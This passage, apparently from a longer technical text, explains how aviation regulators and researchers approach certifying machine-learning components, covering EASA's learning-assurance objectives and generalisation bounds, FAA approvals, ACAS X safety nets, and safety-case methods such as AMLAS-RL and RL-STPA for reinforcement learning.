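The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency as saying that checks should shift to the learning process and to whether the data are correct, complete and representative. EASA expected the main challenge to be guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would perform adequately on new data in operation.

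EASA and the company Daedalean developed a process for this. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. Learning adds a second V, so the whole process looks like a W:

1. Set the requirements for the system and decide which of them apply to the learned component.
2. Collect and prepare the data.
3. Plan the learning process and train the model.
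4. Verify the learning process.
5. Build the version of the model that will run on the aircraft, then verify and integrate it.
6. Verify the data and the learning independently.
7. Check the component, and then the whole system, against the requirements.

EASA sets numbered objectives within this process. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several of them, and the last column of the table below shows how close each one comes to being a procedure.

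| Objective | What the developer has to do | Procedure or goal |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define quality requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and check the data against them | Procedure, but the developer sets the requirements |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data | Procedure, but the developer chooses the measures |
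| LM-03 | Identify the training software and hardware, and qualify them if they are to count as evidence | Procedure |
| LM-04 | Give quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises | Goal |
| LM-06 | Document all changes between the trained model and the version on the aircraft, and show that they do not degrade its behaviour | Procedure for the documents, goal for the rest |

LM-04 is the hardest of these. A simple bound of this kind, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

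true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent test cases. With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a model that errs in 1 per cent of tests has a true error rate of at most 2.2 per cent. Reducing the added term to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million cases. Like the 3/n bound for clean runs, this one holds only if the tests match the conditions of use.

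Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a project under the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, has investigated practical methods for LM-04, and EASA suggests ways to meet some of the objectives. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for achieving them. Developers therefore often have to propose their own way of showing that they have met an objective.

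For explainability, EASA expects developers and certifiers to be able to trace and justify a model's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps and rule extraction as possible techniques, but both have known weaknesses, as the Pong agents' importance maps and the drones' extracted rules showed. Where full insight is not achievable, EASA expects additional safety measures.

### From supervised to reinforcement learning

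EASA has extended its guidance in stages. Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, covers machine learning systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under human oversight (Level 2). The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in certification projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the paper focuses on offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers, and does not fully address reinforcement learning. EASA also said it would not initially accept learned components at assurance levels A and B, where a failure could do the most harm.

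The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications instead. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, deliberately choosing a function at the low level D. The company described the network, the conditions for its use, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved a way for such evidence to meet its rules. This precedent applies to a network that has finished learning and only gives advice. The FAA's first approvals will not extend to systems that keep learning in operation, such as simulated agents that update their policies during a run.

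EASA's formal rules are at an earlier stage. They build on Issue 02 (EASA, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*). The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without known answers. EASA plans to extend the framework to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments. EASA also plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

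Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. EASA (2026) released it in June for ten weeks of comments. In a conference paper that September, EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal, and EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* lists it as "Proposed Issue 3".

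*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), by the blogger mefby, summarises the proposal's foreword and introduction. In them, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning or reasoning system, and aims to keep the remaining uncertainty within limits. Developers have to declare the operational design domain, the range of conditions the system is built to handle. EASA calls this a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer who cannot trace an action to the requirement that produced it can still check whether it took place under conditions that the developers had declared and checked.

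For the prey, the domain might specify the size of the surface, the number of barriers and the predator's speed. That would show that nobody had tested the prey against a predator that patrols the edge, but not that the prey avoid the centre, since they can do so without leaving the domain. The proxy therefore replaces only part of what traceability provides.

In its treatment of symbolic AI, EASA distinguishes conventional programs, in which people write every rule into the code and can trace it, from systems in which a reasoning engine derives conclusions from a knowledge base. The second kind needs new checks even though people can inspect the knowledge base, as with XCON.

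In both cases, the evidence has to concern the material that shapes the behaviour, which is the knowledge base for a symbolic system and the data or training scenarios for a learning system. This material should be correct and complete, but completeness is much easier to check in a knowledge base. The ONCOCIN checker could list every combination of conditions and mark the ones without a rule, whereas nobody has such a list of the situations a prey agent might meet.

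Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to specify the training data. In supervised learning, developers can inspect the examples before training starts, and training does not change them. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting. The data depend on the simulator, the reward and the agent's policy at the time, so developers cannot approve them before training.

### Starting from a complete table

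In one special case, developers can get back almost everything that traceability offers. Where researchers train networks to imitate the advice tables of the ACAS X collision avoidance systems, the table serves as a complete specification. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, combine the two for simplified versions of the system:

1. Train a network to imitate the table.
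2. Run the network on every entry in the table.
3. Store the entries that it gets wrong in a second, much smaller table.
4. In flight, look in the small table first, and use the network only if the situation is not there.

The combined system gives the same advice as the original table for every entry. In the best designs, the network reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries by itself. The result was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. Even a badly trained network would be safe to use this way, but it would need a larger table of corrections.

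All four steps are defined procedures, and the second tests every entry in the table. But the guarantee applies only to the points in the table, and a real aircraft will usually be between them. An earlier version of the method used formal verification to cover the regions between points, but only for a much smaller set of situations. The full ACAS X systems also have up to 10,000 times as many states as the simplified ones.

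The method requires someone to know the right action for every state beforehand, and no such table exists for the prey.

### Safety cases for reinforcement learning

Developers can use a safety case to organise evidence when no complete specification exists. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how to build one for a learned component in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The work starts from safety requirements for the whole system and runs alongside development. Each stage has activities to carry out, documents to produce and a template for its part of the safety argument. If verification reveals a failure, the developers may have to revisit the data, the training or even the requirements.

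*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts this method under the name AMLAS-RL. Its example is a vehicle in a goods delivery system that uses reinforcement learning to learn to navigate to a goal. AMLAS-RL keeps the six stages but accounts for the reward and the loop between the agent's actions and the situations it meets.

The reward constructed in stage 4 can invalidate checks made on the data in stage 3, because it influences which situations the agent explores and therefore which data it collects. Suppose a modeller confirms in stage 3 that the prey's training includes enough encounters in the open, then raises the penalty for a capture from 1 to 24 in stage 4. The prey learn to stay behind barriers, so the training data now contain few encounters in the open and the earlier check no longer holds. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*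 leaves this overlap between the stages to future work, along with a trial on a physical robot trained in simulation.

AMLAS-RL defines a procedure for building the argument, so a reviewer can see whether a stage or document is missing. The strength of the argument still depends on the evidence developers provide. A template can require proof that the vehicle avoids collisions, but people have to decide whether 3,000 test runs without a collision are enough and whether the simulator is realistic.

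*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts an established method of hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how a system's control actions could lead to harm, and applies it to an agent that has to avoid obstacles in wind. The analysis divides the agent's task into subtasks, evaluates each one and derives safety requirements. If the agent fails to meet any of these, the developers change the training and the reward, then repeat the cycle until it meets them all.

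After the first round of analysis, the agent was judged safe to use only in conditions close to those of its training, with obstacles of constant size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. The agent had sometimes come too close to obstacles, so the developers added a penalty to the reward. *RL-STPA* describes this as a penalty for "exceeding the minimum distance", which, taken literally, would punish the agent for staying farther away than required. A reader can tell what was meant, but a training program would apply the formula as written. Training with a changed reward also produces a new network, so the developers have to repeat their tests after every correction.

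Limiting the conditions of use is practical for a drone, because its operator can measure the wind and keep the drone on the ground when it is too strong. It is less useful to a modeller who builds a simulation to find out what happens under new conditions. If the evidence covers only the conditions of training, it doesn't show whether the learned behaviour is valid under the conditions the modeller wants to study.
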